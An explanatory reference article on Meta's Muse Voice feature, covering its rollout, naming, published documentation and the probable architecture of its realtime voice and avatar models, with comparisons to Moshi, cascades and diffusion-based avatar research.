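# Muse Realtime Voice and Muse Realtime Avatar, the models behind Meta's Muse Voice

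## What Muse Voice is and what Meta has published about it

Muse Voice is a feature of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. It lets people talk with the agent as on a phone call, or face to face with an animated character on the screen. It runs on two models: Muse Realtime Voice, which handles the spoken dialogue, and Muse Realtime Avatar, which produces video of the character, whose face and gestures follow the speech. Meta began rolling out the feature in the United States on 5 November 2026.

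Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps rather than only answering questions. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, and people use it through a chat window much like a text thread. They can name their agent, make an avatar for it and set how it communicates. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), lists tasks such as opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating on the user's behalf. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or making a purchase. It can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that issues a one-time card to hide the user's real card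 details.

A person on a call with Muse is giving instructions to software that can send messages and spend money. Meta suggests using voice on a walk or with one's hands full, but does not explain in its announcement how approval works when the user is not looking at a screen.

### What a user gets

The main public description of the feature is Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026), a short newsroom post that WebWire also carried as a press release under the same title. To start talking, a user taps the phone icon in the top-right corner of the Muse app on a phone, the web or a Mac. The user can choose voice only, the avatar beside the written conversation, or the avatar full screen, and can interrupt Muse in the middle of an answer.

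Meta offers hundreds of voices, and users can switch between them at any time. Its two examples are the energy of a New Yorker and the flair of a pirate, so at least some of the voices differ in character or manner of speaking, not just in pitch and accent. The default avatar is a cartoon figure nicknamed "Jolly", according to *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Users can replace it with a person, an animal or another character. The report also describes people making their avatars dance and sharing the result on Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp.

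According to Meta, the avatar moves while the user is talking as well as while Muse is answering, so that the user can tell it is following along. This requires more than matching lip movements to a reply, because the system also has to produce suitable expressions during the user's turn, when there is no outgoing speech to animate.

Most of the uses Meta proposes depend on back-and-forth conversation. A user can plan a trip from a half-formed idea, or rehearse a job interview, a presentation or a pitch. In other uses, the user gives Muse tasks during the call, and Muse works on them in the background while the conversation continues.

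### Dates and availability

Meta first showed the feature at Connect, its product event, in September 2026. gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars* (2026), a summary dated 24 September, lists video avatars among the event's additions to Muse, along with email addresses for the agent and the ability to control a Mac. The avatars were only a preview then, and the release came six weeks later, with the newsroom post of 5 November. Some reports, including IT之家's, give the date as 6 November, probably because the post went up at 18:30 UTC, which was 02:30 on 6 November in Beijing.

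The rollout covers only the United States. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*, confirmed this limit a day after the launch. Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet*, pointed out that Apple's Canadian App Store did not yet carry the Muse app. News searches up to early December 2026 found no launch in another country.

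Meta also plans to bring the feature to its AI glasses and the Muse Charm, a small gadget it showed at Connect. NDTV compared the Charm to a keychain or a Tamagotchi and reported that it would have a voice and an animated avatar, with a release expected before the end of 2026. In the November post, Meta promised that "voice conversations" were "coming soon" to the glasses and the Charm, but did not mention the avatar in that sentence. It is unclear whether Muse Realtime Avatar will run on either device, or whether the Charm's animated figure will use some simpler method.

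### Names that are easy to confuse

Meta used the name "Muse" for a family of models for five months before also giving it to an agent. As a result, several products with similar names do different things.

- Muse Spark is a general-purpose model, which Meta released on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as the first of the Muse family and as a reasoning model that works with images as well as text and can use tools. It is not the agent.
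- Meta AI Voice Conversations is an older voice mode, and it belongs to a different product: Meta AI, the company's assistant. TestingCatalog (2026) reported its launch on 12 May, with Muse Spark as the model behind it. Users could already interrupt, change the subject or switch languages, and the assistant could generate images and bring up recommendations as they talked.
- Muse Voice Transcribe, released on 1 September 2026, turns speech into text and does not talk back. As KNTS, in *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time dictation on Mac*, explains, Mac users hold down the Fn key and their words appear in whatever app they have open. It also handles voice input in Muse Code.
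- Muse Realtime Voice is the model that conducts the conversation in Muse Voice. The feature and the model are easy to mix up. In the newsroom post Meta mostly calls the feature "voice and expressive avatars" and keeps the longer name for the technology underneath.

Since the May launch, Meta had already had a voice product that people could interrupt. In November, Muse Voice added the animated character, the large choice of voices and a connection to an agent that acts for the user. Meta does not say in the announcement whether Muse Realtime Voice was developed from the earlier voice mode, or whether Muse Voice Transcribe plays any part in it, and the shared names are weak evidence either way.

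### What Meta has published, and what it has not

The newsroom post is a two-minute read for customers. It covers the features, where people can use them and the devices to come. It names the two models and says that responses arrive "right away", but it gives no figures for speed or picture quality and doesn't explain how either model works.

Meta's technical account is *Bringing your Muse to life*, a post on its research site. The newsroom post links to it from the words "Muse Realtime Avatar", but "Muse Realtime Voice", in the same sentence, has no link. This is consistent with the research post being mainly about the avatar model, and it suggests that Meta has published no equivalent for the voice model.

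IT之家 reports that, according to Meta, the video is upright, measures 448 by 768 pixels and runs at 25 frames per second, and the delay before a reply is about 870 milliseconds. It also says that the voice model generates what to say and how to say it together, and that the avatar model uses the same stream of data to produce expressions, lip shapes and body movements. None of this is in the newsroom post, so it probably comes from the research post, though IT之家 credits the figures only to Meta.

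The executive post that drew coverage was a thread by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the company's social network Threads. IT之家 reported that it announced the launch of real-time voice and expressive avatars. The help menu on Meta's newsroom site lists Quest headsets, AI glasses, Facebook, WhatsApp and several other products, but not Muse. There may well be instructions inside the app.

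Several kinds of document that often come with a new model seem to be missing. Web and news searches for the two models by name turn up:

- no research paper, which would normally set out a model's design, its training data and its results against rival systems
- no system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards) and no separate safety evaluation
- no developer access through an API, the kind of interface that lets outside programs call a model directly
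- no downloadable weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need in order to run a model on their own machines

The absence of a paper is less certain than the other absences, because one could be on a preprint server unnoticed.

Meta treats some of its other Muse models differently. It offered Muse Wonder, its most capable model series, through the Meta Model API on the day of release (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Developers can use Muse Voice Transcribe through the same API. Meta also made the weights of Muse Glimmer available to download, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, gives instructions for running the model with its own software library.

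Outsiders can study Muse Realtime Voice and Muse Realtime Avatar only by using the app. They can time a call with a stopwatch or a screen recording, but the result includes time added by the phone, the network and Meta's servers, and they cannot tell how much of it comes from each model. They must rely on Meta's own statements for the design of the models and for any figure measured inside its systems.

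### Four ideas behind the technology

A live conversation leaves no time to finish a whole reply before sending it, so the system streams its output, sending each piece while it is still making the rest. For video, each piece is a chunk, a short run of frames that the model generates together. HeyGen, a company that sells avatar videos, says its own system generates the first chunk entirely from a still reference of the character. It says each later chunk also uses data from the edge of the previous one, so that the avatar can keep speaking naturally across the join.

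Streaming works only if generation keeps pace with playback. A chunk of *n* frames played at *r* frames per second lasts *n*/*r* seconds, so the system has to deliver the next chunk within that time. At Meta's 25 frames per second, a hypothetical ten-frame chunk would last 0.4 seconds. If the system regularly took half a second to generate each chunk, it would run out of frames and the character would freeze.

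Response time is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the first sound and picture of the reply. It is separate from how smoothly the reply plays. A system can sustain 25 frames per second but take three seconds to start, or it can start quickly and then stutter. Responding quickly is difficult partly because the system must first determine whether the user has finished speaking or only paused, which engineers call endpointing.

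Speech tokens let a language model process sound. A language model predicts the next item from a fixed list, which suits text because text already consists of separate symbols, but sound is a continuous wave. A speech tokenizer cuts the wave into short slices and replaces each slice with the number of the closest match in a list it learned during training. If each token stood for 80 milliseconds, one second of speech would become 12 or 13 numbers. The language model can continue this sequence as it would continue a sentence, and a decoder turns the new numbers back into sound. Tokens can preserve things a transcript loses, such as a laugh or a doubtful tone. Meta does not mention speech tokens in its announcement, so any claim that Muse Realtime Voice uses them is an inference.

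Diffusion models generate pictures and video by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. Each step requires running a large neural network, which for a long time made the method too slow for conversation. One remedy is to train the model to reach a good result in only a few steps. Another is to make it causal, so that each new stretch of video depends only on what came before it and the model can begin without knowing how the clip will end. Lemon Slice (2025), another avatar company, combined the two in a model with 20 billion parameters that generates 20 frames per second on a single graphics processor.

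## How Muse Realtime Voice conducts a conversation

IT之家 reports that Muse Realtime Voice generates what to say and how to say it together. Outside Meta's research post, this is the most specific clue to how the model works. IT之家 is paraphrasing in Chinese, so Meta's English may be more exact. The paraphrase refers only to "information" about the words and the delivery, which could mean finished sound, speech tokens, or a written reply with notes on how to read it aloud.

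Systems with very different designs can offer the features that Meta announced, such as interruption, a choice of voices and background tasks, so they reveal little about how the model works. Meta does not use the term "full duplex" in the announcement or say whether the model works from the sound of the user's voice or from a transcript.

### Cascades and speech-to-speech models

A cascade divides the work among separate models, each of which passes its output to the next:

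1. A speech recogniser takes in the sound of the user's voice and produces a transcript.
2. A text language model takes in the transcript, along with the conversation so far, and writes a reply.
3. A speech synthesizer takes in the written reply and produces sound.

A cascade loses the most information when it turns speech into a transcript. The language model receives the same text whether a user says "fine" brightly or through gritted teeth. It also has no audio with which to catch the recogniser's mistakes, such as "fifteen" for "fifty". The synthesizer has to work out from the words alone whether a sentence should sound apologetic or amused, unless the language model adds instructions about delivery.

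In return, engineers can read the text that passes between the models. If the spoken answer contains a wrong date, they can see whether the error came from the recogniser or the language model, and replace the faulty part without touching the others. They can also check a written reply before anyone hears it.

A speech-to-speech model uses one network to process the user's speech and generate a spoken reply. An encoder turns the speech into tokens or a similar numerical form, the network continues the sequence with tokens for the reply, and a decoder turns those into sound. The user's tone can influence the answer because the speech isn't first converted to text. The model can also determine the reply's words and tone of voice together. But if the reply gives a wrong date, the cause is harder to trace than it would be with separate models, because mishearing, bad reasoning and mispronunciation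 all happen inside the same network. Correcting the error usually requires more training.

Kyutai, a French research lab, has built both kinds of system. It released Moshi, a speech-to-speech model, in 2024, and followed it in 2025 with *Unmute*, a cascade that adds Kyutai's speech recognition and synthesis to any text model a developer chooses. Kyutai said it chose a cascade for Unmute because, although Moshi was faster and sounded more natural, text models were better at reasoning, learning from examples in a prompt, and function-calling, which lets a model use other software. This was Kyutai's judgement of its own models in 2025, and speech models have improved since. Still, an agent like Muse depends heavily on function-calling, so Meta would have faced the same choice.

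### Moshi and full duplex

A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, as people on a telephone can. Many speech-to-speech models instead wait for the user to finish, produce a complete answer and then wait again.

Défossez, Mazaré, Orsini and colleagues (2024) presented *Moshi* as the first full-duplex spoken language model to work in real time. It treats a conversation as parallel streams, with one audio stream for the user and another for itself, and both run all the time, including during silences. The system cuts each stream into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 frames per second. Eight tokens describe each frame, and each token is one of 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to record. One voice therefore needs

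12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second,

a tiny fraction of what an ordinary audio file takes up.

At each frame, Moshi takes in the eight tokens of the user's speech, predicts a text token for the words it is about to speak, and then generates eight audio tokens of its own. Défossez and colleagues call the text stream an "inner monologue" and found that it markedly improved the linguistic quality of the speech. Each frame therefore holds 17 tokens, which comes to more than 200 per second of dialogue, whereas a transcript of one second of speech needs perhaps three or four. To keep up, Moshi's large network runs only once per frame, and a smaller network fills in the individual tokens. Speech takes many more tokens than text, which is one reason speech models have tended to reason less well than text models of similar size.

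Moshi spoke in a fixed voice. Roy, Raiman, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) removed that limit in *PersonaPlex*, a full-duplex model built on Moshi. Before the conversation, the model receives a written description of its role and a short recording of a voice, and it then talks in that role and voice. So Meta's hundreds of voices do not imply a cascade with a separate synthesizer, although a cascade would be an easy way to offer them. Meta does not specify whether a change of voice takes effect mid-sentence or only at the start of a new call.

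By the time Muse Voice came out, several companies had models that could hold a live conversation. *Built in conversational interactivity*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists four models launched between February and May 2026 that could listen, speak and handle interruptions: OpenBMB's MiniCPM-o 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. The article is mainly about a fifth model, TML-Interaction-Small, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. According to the article, GPT-Realtime-2 is among the models that often take a second or more to respond.

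### What happens when the user interrupts

Suppose a user asks about trains to Chicago on Friday and, two seconds into the answer, says "no, Thursday". A turn-based cascade has to do roughly the following:

1. Keep the microphone on during the answer and subtract the assistant's own voice from the recording. Otherwise the assistant would interrupt itself.
2. Detect that the user has started to speak. Many systems wait a few tenths of a second longer in case the sound was only a cough.
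3. Stop playback, throw away any sound that the phone has received but not yet played, and cancel the unfinished work of the language model and the synthesizer.
4. Trim the record of the conversation. The language model may have written five sentences when the user had heard one and a half. If all five stay in the record, later answers will assume that the user knows what was in them.
5. Transcribe "no, Thursday", decide that the user has finished, and write a new answer.

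Trimming the record is easy to overlook. A system that skips this step can stop talking promptly but, a minute later, refer to a departure time it never spoke.

Moshi can stop speaking without a separate component to cut it off. Every 80 milliseconds, the model generates another slice of its own audio, which can be speech or silence. As the words "no, Thursday" arrive on the user's stream, silence becomes more likely than speech, because Moshi learned from recordings of real conversations, in which people often stop talking when interrupted. Its own stream contains only what it has generated so far, which is close to what the user has heard, so little needs to be trimmed after an interruption. The phone still has to subtract the assistant's voice from the microphone signal.

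The drawback is that engineers can't correct the model's behavior by adjusting a simple setting, such as a threshold. If a full-duplex model keeps talking through a real objection, or falls silent when someone else in the room laughs, they need to change the training data or add a control outside the model.

Muse Realtime Voice is not necessarily full duplex just because people can interrupt Muse. Users can also interrupt Unmute, which is a cascade, and they could already interrupt Meta AI's voice mode in May 2026.

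### Pauses for thought and "mm-hm"

A turn-based system also has to decide when to start talking. The simplest form of endpointing is to wait for a fixed length of silence. With a half-second limit, every reply comes at least half a second late, and a user who pauses for 0.7 seconds to think gets a reply before finishing the sentence. A one-second limit lets that user finish but makes every reply slower. In the review *Turn-taking in Conversational Systems and Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze (2021) points out that pauses within one person's turn are often longer than the gaps between speakers, so no single limit can separate the two.

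The uses that Meta recommends make this harder, because people take long pauses when they think out loud or plan a trip as they speak. If the assistant starts answering during a pause and the user carries on, the system treats that as an interruption and stops. The user may also have stopped on hearing the assistant's voice, which leaves both silent. An agent may also start work on an instruction that the user was about to qualify.

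A better detector uses the words and intonation as well as the silence. For example, "I'd like to fly to" is unfinished no matter how long the speaker pauses after it. Kyutai (2025) built such a detector into a speech-to-text model for English and French, and calls it semantic voice activity detection. This kind of detector can still mistake a pause for the end of a turn, because someone who says "Book a table for Friday", which is a complete sentence, may be about to add "or Saturday, if they're full".

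Voice assistants can have trouble both responding to and producing short listener sounds such as "mm-hm", which linguists call backchannels. When the user makes one during an answer, it usually means "go on", but a system that reacts to any speech will stop. A human listener would also make these sounds during a user's long story, but a strictly turn-based assistant stays silent until its turn unless engineers add a separate rule for them. A full-duplex model can produce an "mm-hm" in its own stream while the user's stream continues, if its training conversations contained enough of them.

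Meta says the avatar reacts with expressions and gestures while the user talks, but doesn't mention sounds. Someone using only voice may get no sign that Muse is following. A user could test this by telling Muse a long story, pausing mid-sentence, and then saying "mm-hm" during its answer.

### Muse Voice Transcribe and Meta's approach to listening

Meta has disclosed much more about Muse Voice Transcribe, its separate speech-to-text model, than about Muse Realtime Voice. 9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac* describes a single model that transcribes speech as it arrives, tells speakers apart, and detects when someone has finished speaking. Developers have often used separate models for these tasks, and some systems tell speakers apart only after the recording ends.

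DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* explains that speaker labels and end-of-turn markers are extra tokens in the same output as the words. After each chunk of sound, the model either writes something or goes on listening, so it can write a clear word at once and wait for more sound when a word is ambiguous. A recogniser with a fixed delay has to delay every word as long as the difficult ones. Because the same network produces the words and the end-of-turn marker, it can in principle also use the meaning of a sentence to judge whether the speaker has finished.

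The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate. If *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of added words and *N* the number of words that the person really spoke, then

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

DataNorth reports an error rate of 3.1% for Muse Voice Transcribe, or about 31 errors per thousand words. The final text arrives 0.16 seconds after the speaker stops. Both figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Cartesia's Ink-2 had an error rate of 3.4% and a delay of 0.43 seconds. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime was slightly faster than Meta's model, at 0.14 seconds.

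The system is much less accurate at telling speakers apart. In Meta's own tests, its average error on three public test sets was 17.5%, compared with 21.1% to 28.6% for rival systems. Such errors could matter in a call with Muse if a second person in the room says something that sounds like an instruction.

The 0.16 seconds measures how soon the text is ready after speech stops, not how soon a voice assistant could safely reply. The assistant must also judge whether the speaker is about to continue, and a quick transcript of half a sentence isn't enough to tell.

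Meta trained the model on more than 70 languages and had validated 25 of them at launch, according to Eastern Mirror's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe with native support for five Indian languages*. The newspaper also reports that Meta says the model can separate more than 20 voices in recordings over an hour long and follow speakers who switch language partway through.

No available source shows that Muse Realtime Voice uses Muse Voice Transcribe, though it would be technically possible. Outside developers can build a cascade with Meta's transcription model as the first stage by using Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice bots. Pipecat has a connector that streams audio to Meta's transcription service and receives interim and final text, and its documentation links to a complete example bot. Pipecat calls the service the "Muse Voice" API, but it gives developers access to transcription,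 not the conversational feature.

Meta could also use the transcriber only to produce text for the written chat, while a speech-to-speech model works directly from the sound. The app can show the avatar beside the chat, and if Meta adds spoken words to the chat, it has to transcribe them.

### Handing a task to the agent

A spoken reply should start within about a second, but booking a trip can take minutes or hours. If one model did both jobs in sequence, the call would go silent while it worked. Shabanov (2026) reported in *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* that Meta presented voice mode at Connect as a way to have long conversations while the agent works in the background. Shabanov also found two unfinished features in the web version of Muse, a calling screen and a tab where users could watch the agent operate its virtual computer. The tab suggests that the agent's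 work runs separately from the conversation.

*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes one of several published ways to separate conversation from planning and tool use. Its agent has two parts, a Talker and a Reasoner, which share a memory. The Reasoner plans, calls tools and writes its conclusions to the memory, and the Talker answers the user quickly from whatever the memory holds. Because that information can be slightly out of date, the Talker can wait for the Reasoner when an answer depends on a new plan. The researchers tried the design on a text-based sleep-coaching agent, but the same division could work for speech.

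*KAME* (Kuroki, Kubo, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to speech. A speech-to-speech model starts answering at once while a text model works out a better response. The system feeds that response into the speech model as it talks, so the rest of the spoken answer can draw on it. On spoken versions of questions from MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the answers were nearly as correct as a cascade's, and the delay was about as short as with the speech model alone. KAME improves an answer within a few seconds, but it does not handle a job that finishes after the conversation has moved on.

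For longer jobs, a developer can use function-calling. In a hypothetical call, a user asks for a hotel near the station on Friday:

1. The speaking model says that it will look, and issues a short structured message with the place, the date and the task.
2. Other software starts the agent and immediately returns a receipt, so the speaking model doesn't have to wait for the result.
3. The agent searches while the user and the speaking model talk about restaurants.
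4. The result comes back as text, and the software adds it to the speaking model's record of the conversation.
5. The speaking model finds a suitable moment to bring it up, and reduces a page of hotels to a sentence or two.

Much can go wrong between these steps. The user may say "actually, make it Saturday" after the search has begun, and the correction has to reach the agent before it acts on the old date. The speaking model may also tell the user that the hotel is booked when it has only the receipt. Questions also have to reach the user, because Muse needs approval for some actions. If two tasks are waiting for approval, the system has to determine which one a spoken "yes" refers to.

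Neither Meta's announcement nor the press coverage explains how Muse Voice handles any of this, but there are some hints about which model receives the handed-off work. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes the Muse Wonder series as built to run personal and professional agents, and Gangwar mentions the two Wonder models among the upgrades to Muse. It is reasonable to infer that Muse Realtime Voice holds the conversation and hands tasks to a Wonder model, but Meta has not confirmed this.

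### Which design fits

IT之家's sentence best fits a speech-to-speech model. Moshi, which generates both text and audio tokens, is an example of how a model could literally generate what to say together with how to say it. The avatar model's use of the same data stream would also make sense if that stream carried timing and tone as well as words.

The best guess is that a speech-to-speech model handles the conversation and a separate text-based agent handles the tasks. A modified cascade is also possible, in which a text model writes a reply with marks for tone, emphasis and pauses, and a synthesizer reads it aloud in any of several hundred voices. A journalist might fairly describe this design as generating the words and the delivery together.

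Meta had a full-duplex voice system at least 18 months before Muse Voice. The Meta AI app launched in April 2025 with a full-duplex demo, which Meta said generated voice directly instead of reading out written responses. The demo had no access to the web, so it lacked the connection to outside information that an agent needs. On a help page, Meta explains that the assistant adds pauses and filler words to sound more natural, and warns that its responses may be inaccurate. It is unknown whether Muse Realtime Voice was developed from this earlier system.

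The evidence that Muse Realtime Voice is full duplex is weaker than the evidence that it is speech-to-speech. The avatar reacts during the user's turn, so some part of the system must be processing the user's speech before the turn ends. But that part could be the avatar model or a simple detector, while the voice model waits for the turn to end.

Neither Meta's announcement nor the coverage of it gives the size of Muse Realtime Voice or describes its training data. Other companies' models are a poor guide to its size, since MiniCPM-o 4.5 has 9 billion parameters and TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion. The most useful recordings for training a full-duplex model keep each speaker on a separate track, so that overlapping speech stays intact, and such recordings are much scarcer than ordinary audio.

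It is also unclear which languages Muse Realtime Voice supports. Muse Voice Transcribe has 25 validated languages, but it is a different model, so Muse Realtime Voice may not support the same ones. The launch was limited to the United States, but that doesn't mean Muse Realtime Voice speaks only English.

Muse Realtime Voice's relation to Muse Spark is just as unclear. Meta may have trained it from Spark, or built it separately and connected it to a larger model for harder questions. Meta described the older voice mode as "powered by Muse Spark" in a post that appears in TestingCatalog's *Meta to release Muse Spark in Voice Mode and Meta Glasses* (2026), but there is no equivalent statement for Muse Realtime Voice. Even that phrase could describe either a version of Spark that can speak or a cascade in which Spark writes the replies.

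## How Muse Realtime Avatar produces a moving character

Muse Realtime Avatar generates the character's picture from the same data that produces Muse's voice. IT之家 describes that data only as a shared stream. *能和Muse打视频电话了！网友整活，自建动态虚拟形象、让AI角色扮演* (2026), a report from another Chinese technology site, 智东西, cites a technical blog post by Meta. According to the report, Muse Realtime Voice generates speech tokens, and the system uses them both to synthesize the sound and to drive the picture.

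This is second-hand evidence that Muse Realtime Voice uses speech tokens, which Meta's newsroom post doesn't specify. Using speech tokens would fit a speech-to-speech model but wouldn't rule out a cascade, because many speech synthesizers also turn text into speech tokens before they produce sound.

Each video frame measures 448 by 768 pixels, or 344,064 pixels in total, about a sixth as many as a full high-definition frame. Most phones therefore have to enlarge the picture to fill the screen. At 25 frames per second, the system has to produce 8.6 million pixels every second while the avatar is visible.

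智东西 dates the blog post to Connect in September. If that is right, the post describes the system at the time of the preview, and Meta may have changed it before the November release. Neither Chinese report gives the avatar model's architecture, size or training data, or the hardware that runs it.

### Keeping the lips and the voice together

Shared tokens let the system start generating the picture before the sound exists. In a simpler design, an animation model has to wait for a speech synthesizer to produce a piece of sound before working out the mouth shapes from it. The tokens also carry tone, so they can guide expressions such as a raised eyebrow as well as lip movements.

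Timing is easier too, because each token usually covers a fixed length of time. Moshi's tokens come in groups that each cover 80 milliseconds, exactly two frames at 25 frames per second. Meta's rate is unknown, but if it were the same, the tokens for the "m" in "maybe" would identify the two frames that need closed lips.

One group of tokens is rarely enough to determine a mouth shape. For example, people round their lips for the "oo" in "soon" while still saying the "s". An animation model therefore works better if it also has the next group or two, but waiting for each one adds 80 milliseconds of delay.

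Sound and video that match perfectly can still fall out of sync on the way to the user. Sound is faster to produce and smaller to send than video, so the system has to hold back the first sound until the first frames are ready. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets broadcasting standards, found that viewers start to notice when sound runs about 45 milliseconds ahead of the picture or 125 milliseconds behind it. One frame at Meta's rate lasts 40 milliseconds, so viewers would notice sound that arrived two frames early.

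A shared stream also simplifies interruptions. *EchoAvatar* (2026) describes a system that turns a stream of speech into a stream of body movement. When the user talks over the avatar, the voice agent stops producing speech, and the avatar stops making speaking movements without a separate instruction. The same should apply to Muse if the tokens stop, but the phone would still have to discard frames it has received but not yet shown, or the mouth would keep moving after the voice stopped.

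### Jolly and the characters that can replace it

Jolly was the public face of Muse well before it could talk. In September 2026, The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* reported that Meta employees were promoting the character with suggestive memes. The November release added live movement for Jolly and for the avatars users had already made.

The characters in 智东西's report vary widely. At Connect, Zuckerberg talked on stage with Agrippa, a figure in a white robe and a laurel wreath. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has a character called Euler, a small white dog in a green coat, which played Wang's boss in a rehearsal of an awkward conversation about posting too many memes. In one of Meta's demonstrations, Muse wears a cowboy hat and plays a hiring manager. One user on X turned Muse into Rem, a blue-haired anime character, and another talked to a red-haired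 cartoon woman called Donna.

The avatar model has to adapt speech movements to faces of very different shapes. A dog's muzzle, for example, doesn't form an "m" or an "oo" the way human lips do. The model also has to move ears, hats and robes along with the face.

The two Chinese reports don't explain how a user creates a character. The app might accept a photograph or draw a character from a written description. Meta's image generator, Muse Image, would be suitable because it can combine several reference pictures, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), but no source connects it to the avatars in Muse Voice.

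Meta's announcement contains no rules on using a real person's face or a character that someone else owns. IT之家 lists people among the possible replacements for Jolly, but "people" could mean invented humans, the user's own likeness or anyone in a photograph. These cases raise different problems. For example, a talking copy of a former partner or colleague could deceive or humiliate someone who never agreed to it.

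Meta had to address a related issue a few months earlier, in July 2026, after announcing that people could generate images in Meta AI by tagging public Instagram accounts as references. Within days, Meta (2026) updated the announcement to explain that it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control. That feature made still images in a different product, so its rules may not apply to a live avatar in Muse.

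As a safeguard, the generated video carries an invisible watermark that can be used to trace a clip's origin, according to 智东西. This could help after someone posts a misleading recording on Instagram or WhatsApp, but it can't stop anyone from making one, and viewers would need the right detector to notice the watermark. 智东西 doesn't say whether the watermark survives cropping, compression or being filmed off the screen with a second phone.

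### Moving a model and generating a video

There are two main ways to animate a character.

The older way is to build a digital model of the character with controls for its parts. For each frame, software predicts a number for each control, such as 0.4 for the jaw and 0.2 for the left eyebrow. A graphics program then moves the model and draws it. At 25 frames per second, a character with 100 controls needs 2,500 numbers per second. Muse's video contains about 26 million color values per second, roughly 10,000 times as many.

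This method needs little enough computation that a phone can draw the character. The character also keeps its shape, because its geometry is stored and never changes. *EchoAvatar* uses predicted motion, as did an older Meta toolkit for cartoon avatars. The toolkit had realistic lip movement, shifting gaze and blinking, and Meta also gave the avatars small facial movements when they were not speaking.

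The drawback is that every character needs a suitable model with working controls. Someone has to determine how the dog's jaw opens and how the robe hangs when an arm moves. Automatic tools can do some of this work, but unusual characters remain difficult.

The other way is to start with a picture of the character and have a neural network generate every pixel of the video frames that follow. The network learns from large numbers of videos how hair swings and cloth folds, so nobody has to build controls for them. In principle, one picture of any character is enough. But the network has to do far more computation, and nothing guarantees that the dog's coat will still be the same green after ten minutes.

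Some systems combine the two by predicting motion in a compact form and then turning it into a picture with a neural network or another learned renderer. *EmbodiedHead* (Zhang, Shen and Li, 2026) joins a diffusion model for facial motion to a renderer that lets errors in the final picture guide training. *AVTR-1* (2026), an openly available system for live avatars, predicts motion five frames at a time. Its motion model has only 153 million parameters, and the system runs in real time on both consumer and data-center graphics cards.

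Several clues suggest that Meta generates video:

- Meta gives a fixed picture size and frame rate. A phone that drew a 3D model itself would normally match the size of its own screen.
- The watermark is in the video, which suggests that Meta's servers produce finished frames and send them to the user.
- According to 智东西, speech tokens drive the avatar model to generate the picture. The report does not mention a 3D model or a separate renderer.
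- Users can choose almost any kind of character, which is much easier when each one doesn't need its own set of controls.
- Both 448 and 768 are multiples of 64. Neural video generators divide pictures into blocks, so their developers often choose such sizes. This is weak evidence, because game and video software also favors round numbers of this kind.

Meta's servers very likely send finished video, and a neural network probably generates the pixels. A server could also draw a 3D model and stream the result, as cloud gaming services do, but this would make the free choice of characters harder to explain. A combined system that predicts motion first would fit all the clues.

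Diffusion is the best guess for how Muse Realtime Avatar generates its character, because it is the usual method in current research on generated avatars. But neither Chinese report mentions it, and Meta could have used something else.

### Meta's earlier avatars

Meta spent years on 3D avatars of real people, mainly for its headsets. Its best results required a lot of data about each person. UploadVR's *Meta Researchers Generate Photorealistic Avatars From Just Four Selfies* explains that the highest-quality system needed a capture rig with more than 100 cameras. A newer method can build a head from four selfies in minutes, at lower quality. Meta also released Ava-256, a dataset of more than 200 million images of 256 people, recorded both in a camera dome and from inside a headset.

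That work was about how a person looks. Meta's research on how people move in conversation is more relevant to Muse. In *From Audio to Photoreal Embodiment* (2024), Ng, Romero, Bagautdinov and colleagues predicted a person's face, body and hand movements from the sound of a two-person conversation. They recorded about eight hours of conversation with four people and divided the work into steps:

1. A diffusion model predicts the facial movements from the audio.
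2. A second model picks rough body poses, about one per second, from a set that it learned during training.
3. Another diffusion model fills in the movement between those poses, at 30 frames per second.
4. A renderer turns the movement into a photorealistic picture of the person.

Picking rough poses first gives variety, such as a shrug in one version and a pointing hand in another. The diffusion model then adds the fine detail that makes movement look natural. Ng and colleagues also found that people judged subtle gestures more accurately on photorealistic figures than on plain gray ones, so plain figures can hide bad motion.

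A year later, Meta had about 500 times as much conversation in the Seamless Interaction dataset (Agrawal, Akinyemi, Alvero and colleagues, 2025), which contains more than 4,000 hours of face-to-face conversation with more than 4,000 participants. The researchers trained models that take the speech of both people and generate matching gestures and facial expressions. Some versions also use the other person's visible behavior, and users can adjust how expressive the avatar is. The models can animate speech from a language model and work with both 2D and 3D characters.

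Muse Realtime Avatar needs similar abilities, since it has to animate artificial speech and react to a real person. Meta may well have reused the data or the methods, but the coverage doesn't confirm this.

A third project, AV-Flow, resembles Muse's shared stream. Researchers at Meta and Stony Brook University presented it in April 2025. It generates the voice, lip movements, expressions and head motion together from text. Stony Brook University's *New AI Model Brings Talking Avatars to Life* (2025) describes the results as highly synchronized. In Muse, the voice model produces the tokens first, so Meta can change the avatar model without retraining a single combined system.

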